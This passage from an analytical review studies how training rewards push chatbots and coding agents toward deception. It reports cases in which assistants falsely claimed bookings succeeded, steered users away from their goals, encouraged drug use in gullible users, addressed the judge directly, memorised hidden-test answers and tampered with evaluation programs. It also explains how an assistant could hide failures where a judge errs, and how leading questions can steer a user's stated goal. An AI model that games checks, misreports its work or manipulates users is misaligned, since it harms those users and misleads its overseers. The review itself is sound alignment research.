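| Scorer | What it knows about the goal | What it sees | When a false claim of success raises the score |
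|---|---|---|---|
| The user, rating on the spot | Her own goal | The conversation and anything else she notices | When she believes it |
| A judge that reads the conversation | A written description | The conversation | When the judge believes it |
| A judge shown later consequences | What the user required | The conversation and an outcome, real or simulated | When the outcome it sees leaves out the failure |
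| Hidden tests | Whatever the tests cover | The finished program as it runs | Never |

Nobody seems to have trained the same assistant with all four scorers and counted its lies, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

### Rewarding the user's approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated less likely, then repeated the process. In most settings, another copy of the same model generated the users' reactions.

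In one setting, a user asks for a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that she can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip with questions such as whether she really wanted to go to New York in that weather. This is similar to Lang and colleagues' hidden error log example, which involves a driver installer instead of a chatbot.

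In other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Before training it had behaved well in almost every setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

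In these experiments, the researchers assumed that every user would reward such behaviour, which they thought unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. So they made most users in that setting give sensible feedback and described a minority as gullible in the background information given to the model. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the gullible users weren't described as gullible in the background information.

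Suppose sensible users rate good advice 1 and encouragement 0, and the gullible 2% do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 on average, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. An assistant that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it rates highly earns 1. Targeting gullible users therefore adds only 0.02 to the average, but it adds a full point in each conversation with one of them, which makes it easier to learn.

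The threshold for how many disguised failures a judge can safely accept depends on its mistakes being spread evenly. A judge that accepts only 2% of disguised failures overall might accept nearly all of those written in an obscure programming language. An assistant that notices this can disguise its failures in that language and be honest in every other language.

Williams and colleagues note that hired annotators are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will score it. It can therefore only use tricks that work on annotators in general. Developers may lose some of this protection if they use a single judge model throughout training, because a trick that works on that model will work every time.

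### Filtering out harmful conversations

The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, so that a user's thumbs-up for a harmful reply would no longer count. They tried general instructions, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried training the assistant to avoid the conversations the filter had rejected. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

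In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming false success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Unlike the judge that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, this filter looked for harmful behaviour and didn't check whether the user had got her ticket, and the reward still came from her thumbs-up. A judge told that the goal was a flight to New York would give no credit to a conversation that ended without a booking, however tactfully the assistant had talked the user out of it. An honest report of the broken tool would also get no credit, so steering the user away from the flight would lose its advantage.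 Steering would regain that advantage if the judge treated the user's change of mind as a new goal and counted that goal as met.

Lying is harder to prevent, because a judge that reads only the messages can't see the tool's error. The judge could require a booking reference, but the assistant might invent one.

Reading the assistant's reasoning might help a judge somewhat. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, but almost always described this as being for their own good. They hadn't trained the model on written reasoning, so the ratings alone had distorted its justifications.

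### Letting the simulated user judge

In October 2026, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* compared the simulated user's private ratings with those of a separate 14-billion-parameter judge as rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The table shows how many checklist requirements the assistant's replies met.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
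| None (assistant before this training) | – | 28.8% |
| Model instructed to act as a user | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Model instructed to act as a user | Simulated user | 40.5% |
| Model trained on real chats | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Model trained on real chats | Simulated user | 41.4% |

With both kinds of simulated user, the assistant did slightly better when the simulated user supplied the reward, and training took less than half the computation. The researchers say these differences are not large. The scores also come from sampling each trained assistant's replies three times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

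The comparison provides little evidence about a judge that knows the goal, because the judge may have known less about the goal than the simulated user did. The simulated user had a short summary of what the real user had wanted, whereas the researchers describe the judge as assessing each reply from the conversation so far. The judge's ability also mattered. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the assistant met only 34.8% of the requirements, even when trained with the better simulated user.

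The checklist might not detect deception either. It covers 1,024 tasks, with ten to twelve requirements for each, and another language model checks the assistant's written replies against them. This check would reveal a missing section or the wrong format. But an assistant that falsely claimed to have tested its code could still meet every requirement about what the code should do and how to explain it. The training conversations were text only and lasted just three turns, so the assistant had no failed bookings to hide.

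Williams and colleagues found that scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, even for their most harmful models. An assistant can therefore score well on these tests even if it has learned to please its users by deceiving them.

### Writing for the judge

A judge that reads the conversation also reads anything the model has written to influence it. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate people in many situations, including a set of role-played social encounters called Sotopia. A language model scored several aspects of each encounter, such as the characters' relationship. The model being trained sometimes inserted remarks aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect, instead of getting on better with the other character.

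The researchers added a second language model to detect these remarks, which were then penalised during training. The rate at which it detected them fell from about 20–25% to almost zero, which suggests that a penalty can suppress an obvious trick. But the rate includes only what the detector recognised, and the penalty rewarded the model for avoiding detection, so subtler appeals to the judge might have survived. Something similar happened in the booking task when the filter stopped the lies.

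The model in this experiment was learning to simulate people, so the result doesn't show that an assistant would do the same. But a chatbot's judge would also read text written by the model it was scoring, and that text could influence the judge even if it was given a description of the user's goal. For example, an assistant planning a trip could add a paragraph that reads like an independent check of the budget.

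In two other sets of tasks, *OdysSim* used judges that subtracted points for mistakes. The models learned to write short replies, such as "I'm fine", because these gave the judges little to criticise. The replies did contain few mistakes, so the judges weren't deceived, but counting mistakes was a poor measure of how well a model imitated a person. *OdysSim* fixed this by scoring replies against a list of criteria instead, and in one set of tasks it also rewarded replies similar in length and wording to those of real people.

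*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a related problem with judges of web pages. Judges that read only a page's source code were vulnerable to models that exploited the code's length. The team added a judge that has the same kind of goal but better access to the result, because it opens the page in a browser and tries its features. They report that this judge resists this kind of exploitation.

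### Judging after the consequences

Delaying the verdict until the user has acted on the assistant's advice can also give a judge better evidence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates what would happen next and shows it to the evaluator before asking for feedback.

Let m be the assistant's message, a the user's action after reading it, and U(a, s) the value of that action if the world is in state s. The evaluator's score is then roughly

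on the spot: E[U(a, s)], with s drawn from the evaluator's belief after reading m

in hindsight: E[U(a, s)], with s drawn from a simulator that hasn't read m

The message affects the user's action in both cases, as it should, because good advice helps her choose well. But only the on-the-spot score also rises when the message makes the evaluator too optimistic about the world.

Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying nothing is worth 0, a suitable television at the lowest price would be worth 1, and an unsuitable one is worth −1. An assistant that tells the truth gets 0. If it lies and she believes it, she expects the purchase to be worth 1 when she buys it, but it is actually worth −1.

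The simulator can also be wrong. If it mistakenly gives the television 8K resolution with probability e, the lie scores

e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

The lie therefore scores worse than the truth unless the simulator is wrong more than half the time. This depends on the simulator making the same mistakes whatever the assistant says. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the simulator read the assistant's claim, a more convincing lie could make it wrong more often.

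Even a simulator that never reads the conversation can have mistakes that an assistant learns to exploit. For example, if the simulator always makes one cheap brand last ten years, the assistant will score well by recommending that brand. The assistant could exploit this scoring error without persuading anyone of anything false about the brand.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customer couldn't, and it had to find out the customer's requirement. A 70-billion-parameter model simulated both the customer's feedback and the consequences, and the assistants had 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose while the real value of customers' choices fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer that two televisions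 had 8K resolution when neither did.

So an evaluator that had access to the customer's requirement, and was much larger than the assistant, still rewarded it for false claims. This is the closest available evidence on the transcript judge that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. A separate judge might accept fewer claims than a model playing a customer, but without the table of features it too would have trouble spotting false ones.

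In one study, 200 people chose products with the help of an assistant trained on either immediate feedback or simulated hindsight. They read replies that the researchers had generated beforehand. The table shows the average results.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
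| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the time, although one was much worse for them. This is strong evidence that showing the evaluator the consequences can weaken the incentive to deceive, at least when the consequences are easy to simulate. The shop had a table of which product had which features, but no such table exists for advice about a difficult conversation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

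In addition, only the participants who bought something found out whether it met their requirement. If training worked the same way, an assistant might never lose reward for talking someone out of a suitable purchase. The booking assistant that questioned the weather in New York could exploit a similar lack of feedback.

The Qwen Team call users the most faithful judges of coding assistants and consider their feedback relatively robust, because it reflects how useful the work actually was. Training on this feedback raised their model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. The shop experiment suggests that this robustness depends on when users give feedback. A programmer who has run the code knows much more about it than one who has only read the assistant's summary.

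### Gaming tests without fooling anyone

Hidden tests don't depend on what the assistant says about its work. But coding agents, which write and run code on their own, can still pass tests without doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their programs until those tests passed. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used several of the features together, as the written specification required.

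Every model could pass nearly all of the visible tests, but many of the resulting programs did much worse on the held-out tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap in pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs and looked up the answers. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. The gaps tended to be larger for longer programs, although program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

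Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, their term for exploiting a flawed score. This probably overstates the amount of hacking, because an agent that honestly tried and failed to make two features work together would also have a gap. The larger gaps among weaker models may partly reflect such failures. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which counts a solution as reward hacking only if it fails the hidden tests and a monitor finds that it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers.

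In these tasks, the agents worked toward tests they could see, and held-out tests revealed the problem. Hiding the tests used for scoring should therefore help, provided they stay hidden. The Qwen Team tried to keep them hidden in training tasks taken from real software projects. They deleted later changes that might reveal the solution and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, but their model still found ways to look for shortcuts.

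| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking for a fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Retrieving a solution was associated with a higher pass rate, but most attempts to tamper with the tests or overfit to them were not. These are only correlations. If the model tampered more often when it was already failing, the low pass rate wouldn't show that tampering was useless.

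The Qwen Team then used better tests and monitored how the model reached its solutions. Across three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks the model passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Gaming a test is a scoring error, because the test result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The memorising compiler would still pass the visible tests even if a reviewer had seen all of its code and knew it was fake. This can harm the user as much as a lie can. Better tests may fix the problem, but making the judge harder to persuade won't.

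*FrogNano* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its list of suspicious behaviours by coding agents. It counts obtaining the contents of hidden tests as reward hacking. If an agent says that its tests pass when there is no record of a successful run, the paper reports this but doesn't count it as a hack. The false statement might mislead a user, but it can't change the result of a hidden test.

A developer who adds a monitor to fix a scoring error can bring back an incentive to win approval. If the monitor is a language model that reads how the assistant reached its solution, and the assistant loses reward when the monitor finds cheating, the assistant can gain by making a copied solution look like its own work.

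Using a model to check the tests doesn't carry this risk. Before training began, the Qwen Team had a model look for tests that didn't match their instructions, including tests that treated a typo as the correct output. That model examined only the tasks, not the assistant's work, so the assistant couldn't influence its verdict.

### Training without a judge

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by using neither a judge nor a description of the goal. Their method is based on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. A programmer has little influence over the program when typing the only plausible end to a line of code, but a lot when choosing between two algorithms. The assistant should therefore write the predictable text and leave the choices to the person.

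The researchers take a finished program, cut it off at a random point, and use a language model to estimate how predictable the next pieces of text are. They train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold:

P(continuation | program so far) > 2^(−η)

In the simulations, η was 0.32, so the threshold was about 80%. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 60%. The first three together have a probability of about 92%, but adding the fourth reduces it to 55%, which is below the threshold, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

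The assistant learns by copying text, so it can't get more reward by persuading anyone that its work is good. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they preferred it to an untrained assistant whose suggestions the researchers had limited in length. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. In simulations, it raised a programmer model's success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained in the usual way to copy programs.

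But this method trains the assistant to do what the user was about to do anyway, so it has no reason to suggest a better algorithm or find a bug she hasn't noticed. If she makes a predictable mistake, the assistant may complete it, since the researchers didn't remove incorrect programs from the training data. They describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward and tested it only on competitive programming problems. An assistant probably couldn't plan a trip this way, because the user wants it to work out things that she hasn't.

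### What would show less incentive, or none

Laidlaw and colleagues predict "less incentive for deception" with their judge than with RLHF. The shop experiment supports this prediction for judges that see consequences, but not for those that see only the conversation. The booking task could test it more directly. Developers could train one assistant on the user's thumbs-up, another on the verdict of a judge that knows the goal and reads the messages, and a third on the verdict of a judge that can also read the tool's log. If the second assistant lied less often than the first, knowing the goal would have helped even without better access to the outcome.

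Showing that there is no incentive would be much harder. An assistant might never lie only because it didn't find a lie that worked during training. Developers would need to know whether the assistant has any way of disguising failed work that would score higher than honesty. They could look for one by training a separate model solely to make the judge approve failed work.

If the judge in such a test caught all 300 disguised failures in a random sample, developers could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 1% of failures like those. But they would learn little about disguises that didn't appear in the sample, and a stronger assistant might discover some.

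## Whether the assistant learns to exploit errors in the simulated user

Even a judge that could not be fooled would be scoring conversations with a simulated user, not a person. In the chatbot version that Laidlaw and colleagues sketch, the simulated user is part of the environment, like the blocks in Minecraft, and does not provide the reward. Reinforcement learning finds whatever raises the reward in its training environment, including habits that would fail anywhere else.

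Suppose a coding assistant has to find out how a program should handle unusual inputs. It can ask a specific question, which gets the missing detail half the time from both people and simulated users. Or it can tell the user to list every requirement. A language model playing the user has the whole description in its prompt and complies 95% of the time, while people comply only 20% of the time. Training typically runs several conversations from the same starting point and makes the replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the assistant will come to prefer telling the user to list everything. With real people, that habit lowers its success rate from 50% to 20%.

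The judge makes no mistake in this example, because every program that earned the reward was correct. The assistant also doesn't gain by pleasing anyone.

### Changing only the simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* is the most direct test of how much the simulated user matters. Its setup has the structure of an assistance game, though the researchers don't present it as one. The hidden intent z in each conversation, such as rewriting a text concisely, corresponds to θ. The simulated user receives z, while the assistant sees only the conversation. Unlike in Minecraft, the score comes from models, in this case two judges that see both z and the conversation. The simulated user stays frozen while the assistant trains, so the assistant learns a best response to it, as AssistanceZero did.

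The researchers kept the judges, the scoring instructions and the initial assistant the same, and varied only the simulated user. They compared four:

- a 14-billion-parameter model that they instructed to play a user from the first message;
- the same model, but with a real person's first message;
- the same again, with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user;
- a version fine-tuned on what people wrote in about 270,000 real conversations with chatbots.

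They then recruited 283 people, each of whom chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language. Each person talked to two assistants at once for at least five turns and picked the better of the two side-by-side replies each turn. The study used the first and last of the four simulated users. In this table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
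|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user | Untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | Untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | Trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one.

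A benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, scored by a different set of judges, gave a similar ranking. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Personas and real first messages raised this to 61.3%, and the fine-tuned user raised it to 68.4%. Using a stronger model to play the role brought no significant improvement, but a larger fine-tuned user, with 32 billion parameters, raised the win rate to 75.0%.

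The researchers blame distribution shift, meaning that the assistant met different situations after training than during it. Role-playing models are cooperative and predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Two other results fit this explanation. When the researchers tested assistants with the fine-tuned user, the gap between the assistant trained with that user and the one trained with a role-playing user widened as the conversation went on. On the benchmark, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends mostly on solving the problem.

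### Why this isn't yet evidence of approval-seeking

The researchers also paired each assistant with simulated users that it hadn't trained with. The table shows some of the average scores, out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
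| Fine-tuned on a separate set of chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

If the second assistant had found a trick that worked only on the role-playing user, it should have scored higher in the first row than an assistant that had never encountered that user, but it didn't. This can't rule out such tricks, but a simpler explanation is that the second assistant had trained with easy users and never learned to handle difficult ones.

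In the second row, with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on role-play still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people saw no improvement. The scores came from the same two judges that had rewarded it in training, so part of the gain may reflect what those judges score highly, whoever plays the user. The tasks also differed, since people in the study did only writing tasks. Keeping the judges constant let the researchers compare simulated users fairly, but it also meant they couldn't tell how much of the reward depended on fitting those judges' scoring.

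The researchers didn't look for conversations in which the assistant won a judge's approval without serving z any better. Their main test with people also measures approval, because participants chose the reply they preferred. Approval is probably close to what matters for a blog post, but the researchers would have learned little from the same test about an assistant that hid a failed booking.

### When a program does the scoring

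An assistant can also come to depend on its simulated user when no judge is involved. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this "user-simulator hacking" in *LOGIGEN*. Their agents carry out customers' requests by changing a database, for example to book a business trip within a company's travel rules. A program compares the final database with the correct one, ignoring details such as timestamps. The task counts as a success only if the two match, so an agent earns nothing for persuading a customer to be happy with the wrong flight. The program can also measure progress by counting the rows that still differ, much as the Minecraft reward counts blocks.

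In one experiment, two copies of an agent were trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The customer's temperature, which controls how random a language model's wording is, was 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. At 0.1 the customer phrased things in much the same way each time, and at 1.0 its wording varied. The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner.

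Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on a customer-service benchmark in which a different model, GPT-4.1, played the customer. On retail tasks, the low-temperature agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, whereas it stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. With GPT-4.1, the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually scored higher than the low-temperature agent.

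The higher training reward by itself is weak evidence of exploitation, since a predictable customer is easier to serve. The later fall is much better evidence, because the agent got worse with GPT-4.1 while still doing well with DeepSeek-V3.2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but the experiment measured only scores and didn't identify any such phrases. They also describe the fall as a loss of true competence, but GPT-4.1 is another simulated user, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would have done with people.

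They used the higher temperature to address this and didn't retrain the simulated customer. They suggest that future work could use several different models as customers and have them interrupt or make mistakes.

### What retraining the simulated user achieved

Wang and colleagues did retrain theirs. They warn of an agent that "optimizes for simulator approval rather than genuine task success", but this warning comes from their review of earlier research, not from a measurement. In their own experiments, the reward depends on how the final answer compares with a reference.

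A 4-billion-parameter assistant was trained to edit documents and tutor students in maths. The editing score, BLEU, measures how closely the edited document's wording matches a target text.

| Training | Editing score (BLEU) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed, recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

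Training with the prompted user made the assistant worse at editing but better at maths. Training with the fine-tuned user avoided the decline in editing. It beat the prompted version in maths by only 2.2 percentage points, less than the 3.4-point standard deviation of the prompted version's results over three runs.

The drop in editing may have come from the assistant learning to rely on its simulated user. That user could see the target document, so it might have revealed passages for the assistant to copy. But the main results report only task scores and the length of the assistant's replies, not how often the user leaked text or accepted a bad edit, so they don't show what caused the drop.

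Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulated user on conversations in which a much larger language model played the user, although they describe this as grounding it in real human behaviour. Their reference point, the "proxy human", is also a simulator. Their experiment therefore shows that imitating a better simulator can repair some of the damage. The 283-person study is better evidence that learning from real people helps.

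They also prove a limit on how much harm the simulated user's errors can do. Let δᵢ measure how far the simulated user's probabilities for the next message differ from a real person's at turn i, counting from 0. If the reward at each turn is at most Rmax in size, then over H turns

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ Rmax Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

J_real and J_sim are the assistant's expected total rewards with real people and in simulation. Early errors count for more because they affect the rest of the conversation. With five turns, rewards between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.1 at every turn, the gap between J_real and J_sim is at most 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5, out of a possible total of 5. If the whole reward comes at the last turn, as in the paper's experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.4 out of 1, which grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

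In this formula, δ refers to the conversations the trained assistant would have with real people. A simulated user that is accurate on recorded chats can be much less accurate in those conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* raises this problem even for its fine-tuned user, because an assistant that changes during training can steer conversations into situations the recordings don't cover. The simulated user may then behave unrealistically, and the assistant can exploit that.

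The researchers propose two main remedies. One is to start each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continue it for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But the assistant might then never learn to ask questions that only help later, which is one of the main advantages of an assistance game. The other is to collect new conversations between people and the partly trained assistant and retrain the simulated user on them. The researchers did start their conversations with real first messages, but they left the retraining to future work.

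Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, faced a similar problem while training the simulated user itself. They rewarded it for conveying the details of its goal and for sounding like a person, and a small network scored how human it sounded. When they kept that network fixed, the simulated user learned to exploit it within 75 steps by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations. They therefore retrained the network every 25 steps on the simulated user's latest messages.

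This produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned user from the 283-person study. To count as valid, a conversation had to convey at least 80% of the goal's details, end properly and avoid basic faults such as repetition. At least one of three detectors also had to rate the user's messages as more likely real than simulated. Prompted models mostly failed because they didn't sound human, while most fine-tuned ones sounded natural but left out parts of the goal.

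That second fault matters in an assistance game. If the simulated user never mentions her budget, a judge with access to it will penalize the assistant over information it could have obtained only by asking. Even the best of these simulated users failed in more than half of its conversations.

Gul and colleagues could retrain often because they already had the real messages and could generate simulated ones cheaply. Keeping a simulated user accurate while an assistant trains would be more expensive, since developers would need people to talk to each new version of the assistant.

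### Misreading a person without flattering her

A wrong model of people can do harm even if the assistant never tries to please anyone. In the block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human and the robot each have one block left to place. A robot that assumes the human isn't signalling expects her to put her block on the side every time if she wants shape A, and on the side or the top equally often if she wants shape B.

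Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants A. If she places her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in A = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the new belief is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The robot builds A only if it thinks A is more likely than B, so it builds B. Placing the block on top would be worse, because the robot would then be certain that she wants B. A person who wants A therefore has no move that gets it. The same is true whenever b is below one third, the value at which the new belief reaches one half. Assuming she is more rational wouldn't help, since the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake.

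This formula covers a single step and two goals. In a longer task, the human could remove the robot's block, as one Minecraft player did with AssistanceZero.

The robot gains nothing from its mistake. Both players get a reward of 1 for each correct block and -1 for each incorrect one, so when the robot builds B for someone who wants A, they get 0 instead of 2. The robot isn't trying to change what anyone thinks, and a perfect judge would make no difference.

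If the robot expects the human to signal her goal, it becomes certain that she wants A when it sees a block at the side. But the robot's assumption can be wrong too. The table shows how often the human and robot build the right shape when b = 0.2 and A is the goal in 20% of games.

| | Human acts as if alone | Human signals her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she acts as if alone | 80% | 80% |
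| Robot assumes she signals | 60% | 100% |

The 60% arises because people who want B and aren't signalling place their block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong shape. The paper argues for a robot that expects signals because such a robot lets the human get whichever shape she wants. That benefit may be worth some loss of accuracy, but with these numbers the robot's average improves only if some of the people it meets do signal.

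Training only with simulated humans who act as if alone would never reveal the problem. The first robot would succeed 80% of the time, the best possible result with such humans, and its reward would not show that real people were trying to tell it more. AssistanceZero's simulated user doesn't signal either, so an assistant trained with it has no chance to learn to recognize deliberate signals.

### When the simulated user's reactions affect the score

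An error in the simulated user creates an incentive to win her approval only when the assistant can change her reaction in a way that raises the score without improving the outcome.

Suppose an assistant sometimes gives wrong answers. With plain wording, the simulated user thanks it for 30% of them, and with confident wording, for 90%. A judge reads the conversation and passes 50% of the wrong answers that earned thanks, but only 20% of the others. Confident wording then raises the share of wrong answers that pass from 29% to 47%. The gain of 18 percentage points is the product of two differences:

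gain = (0.90 − 0.30) × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.18

The second difference is zero for both the database agents and Wang and colleagues' assistant, because a program computes the reward without considering whether the user was pleased. It is largest when the simulated user supplies the ratings herself.

The 283-person study lies somewhere in between, because its judges also read the user's replies. The researchers could test whether those replies affected the scores by taking conversations in which the assistant had failed, rewriting only the user's expressions of satisfaction, and asking the judges to score them again. If the scores fell, the assistant would have had a reason to please the simulated user. The researchers would also need to check separately whether pleased users ended conversations before discovering a problem, because rewriting the replies wouldn't show this.

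Making the simulated user more realistic reduces the first difference only if real people are harder to win over than the earlier simulated user was. An accurate simulated user misses what people miss, so the assistant will keep gaining from confident wording that fools people until the judge stops counting the simulated user's thanks as evidence.

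## Whether an imperfect belief about the goal rewards steering the evidence

Even when a judge ignores the user's thanks, the assistant has to work out what she wants from what she says, and it can influence what she says. It can therefore steer the evidence, as the coding assistant does when its leading questions make it look as if the user requested a quick patch rather than a full rewrite.

An assistant that follows Bayes' rule exactly can't expect to move its belief in a chosen direction. Let b(θ) be its current belief, a an action such as asking a question, and o whatever it observes next. Averaged over everything it might observe, its new belief is

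Σₒ P(o | a) P(θ | o, a) = Σₒ P(θ, o | a) = b(θ)

The assistant's expected posterior equals its prior. If it knows a question is leading, it expects to hear "the patch", so that answer changes its belief only a little, while the rarer answer "the rewrite" changes it a lot. On average, the two changes cancel out.

This only works if the user's goal doesn't depend on what the assistant does and the assistant interprets her answer with the same probabilities it used to predict that answer. A learned assistant can violate either condition.

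### A leading question

Suppose the user is equally likely to want the patch or the rewrite. The assistant can ask a neutral question, which users answer correctly 80% of the time. Or it can ask, "You'd like the quick patch, wouldn't you?" Users who want the patch say yes 90% of the time, but users who want the rewrite also say yes 70% of the time.

If the assistant does what the answer suggests, it succeeds 80% of the time after asking the neutral question, but only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the time after asking the leading one. An exact assistant therefore asks the neutral question.

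Now give the assistant a learned goal predictor that is 95% confident after any answer to the leading question.

| Answer to the leading question | How often users give it | Exact belief in the patch | Learned belief in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 56.25% | 95% |
| No | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Average | – | 50% | 77% |

A planner that scores its plans with this predictor calculates a 95% success rate for the leading question, so it asks that question. It then delivers a patch to 80% of users, although only half want one.

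The planner chose the question because the predictor gives the answers a lot of weight. The shift toward the patch is a side effect and doesn't require the planner to prefer patches. If patches were also easier to get right, the planner would have a further reason to ask.

Developers could check for this fault by comparing the average belief after the question with the belief before it, here 77% and 50%. But a predictor can pass that test and still cause the planner to overestimate its chance of success. If a question is so confusing that users answer at random, and the predictor assigns 95% probability to whatever they say, the average belief stays at 50%. The planner still estimates a 95% chance of success, but it succeeds only half the time. To avoid both faults, the predictor has to be calibrated, so that it is right in 95% of the cases where it assigns 95% probability.

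### What retraining repairs

Training on sampled goals can calibrate the predictor, because the training program has each simulated user's real goal. AssistanceZero's goal head, for example, is trained with a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the real goal. In 1,000 conversations with the leading question, 800 users say yes, and 450 of those want the patch. Over those 800 conversations, the loss averages 1.34 if the predictor is 95% confident in the patch, and 0.69, the lowest possible average, if it is 56.25% confident. Training therefore moves the predictor toward the exact belief. The planner's estimate for the leading question is then only 60%, so it goes back to the neutral one.

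The planner helps with this repair because, as long as it overrates the leading question, it keeps asking that question, and the resulting conversations expose the mistake. The opposite mistake could last much longer. If the predictor failed to learn anything from a useful question, the planner would rarely ask it, so the training data would contain few examples to learn from.

However, the frequencies come from the simulated user. Suppose she has the task description in front of her and is hard to lead, so she says yes 95% of the time if she wants the patch and 5% of the time if she wants the rewrite. Then 95% confidence is correct in training, the leading question succeeds 95% of the time there, and more of the same training won't change this. With the real users from the table, the same assistant would succeed 60% of the time.

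To discover this, developers would have to ask real people afterwards what they had wanted.

### Choosing what the user will want

So far the user's goal has stayed the same and the assistant has misread it. Stuart Armstrong has argued that the robot in CIRL can also influence what the human goes on to pursue, as well as learn about it. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, he gives the robot a manipulative first action, which could be anything from propaganda to brain surgery. The robot can predict that the human will pursue one reward if it takes this action and another if it doesn't.

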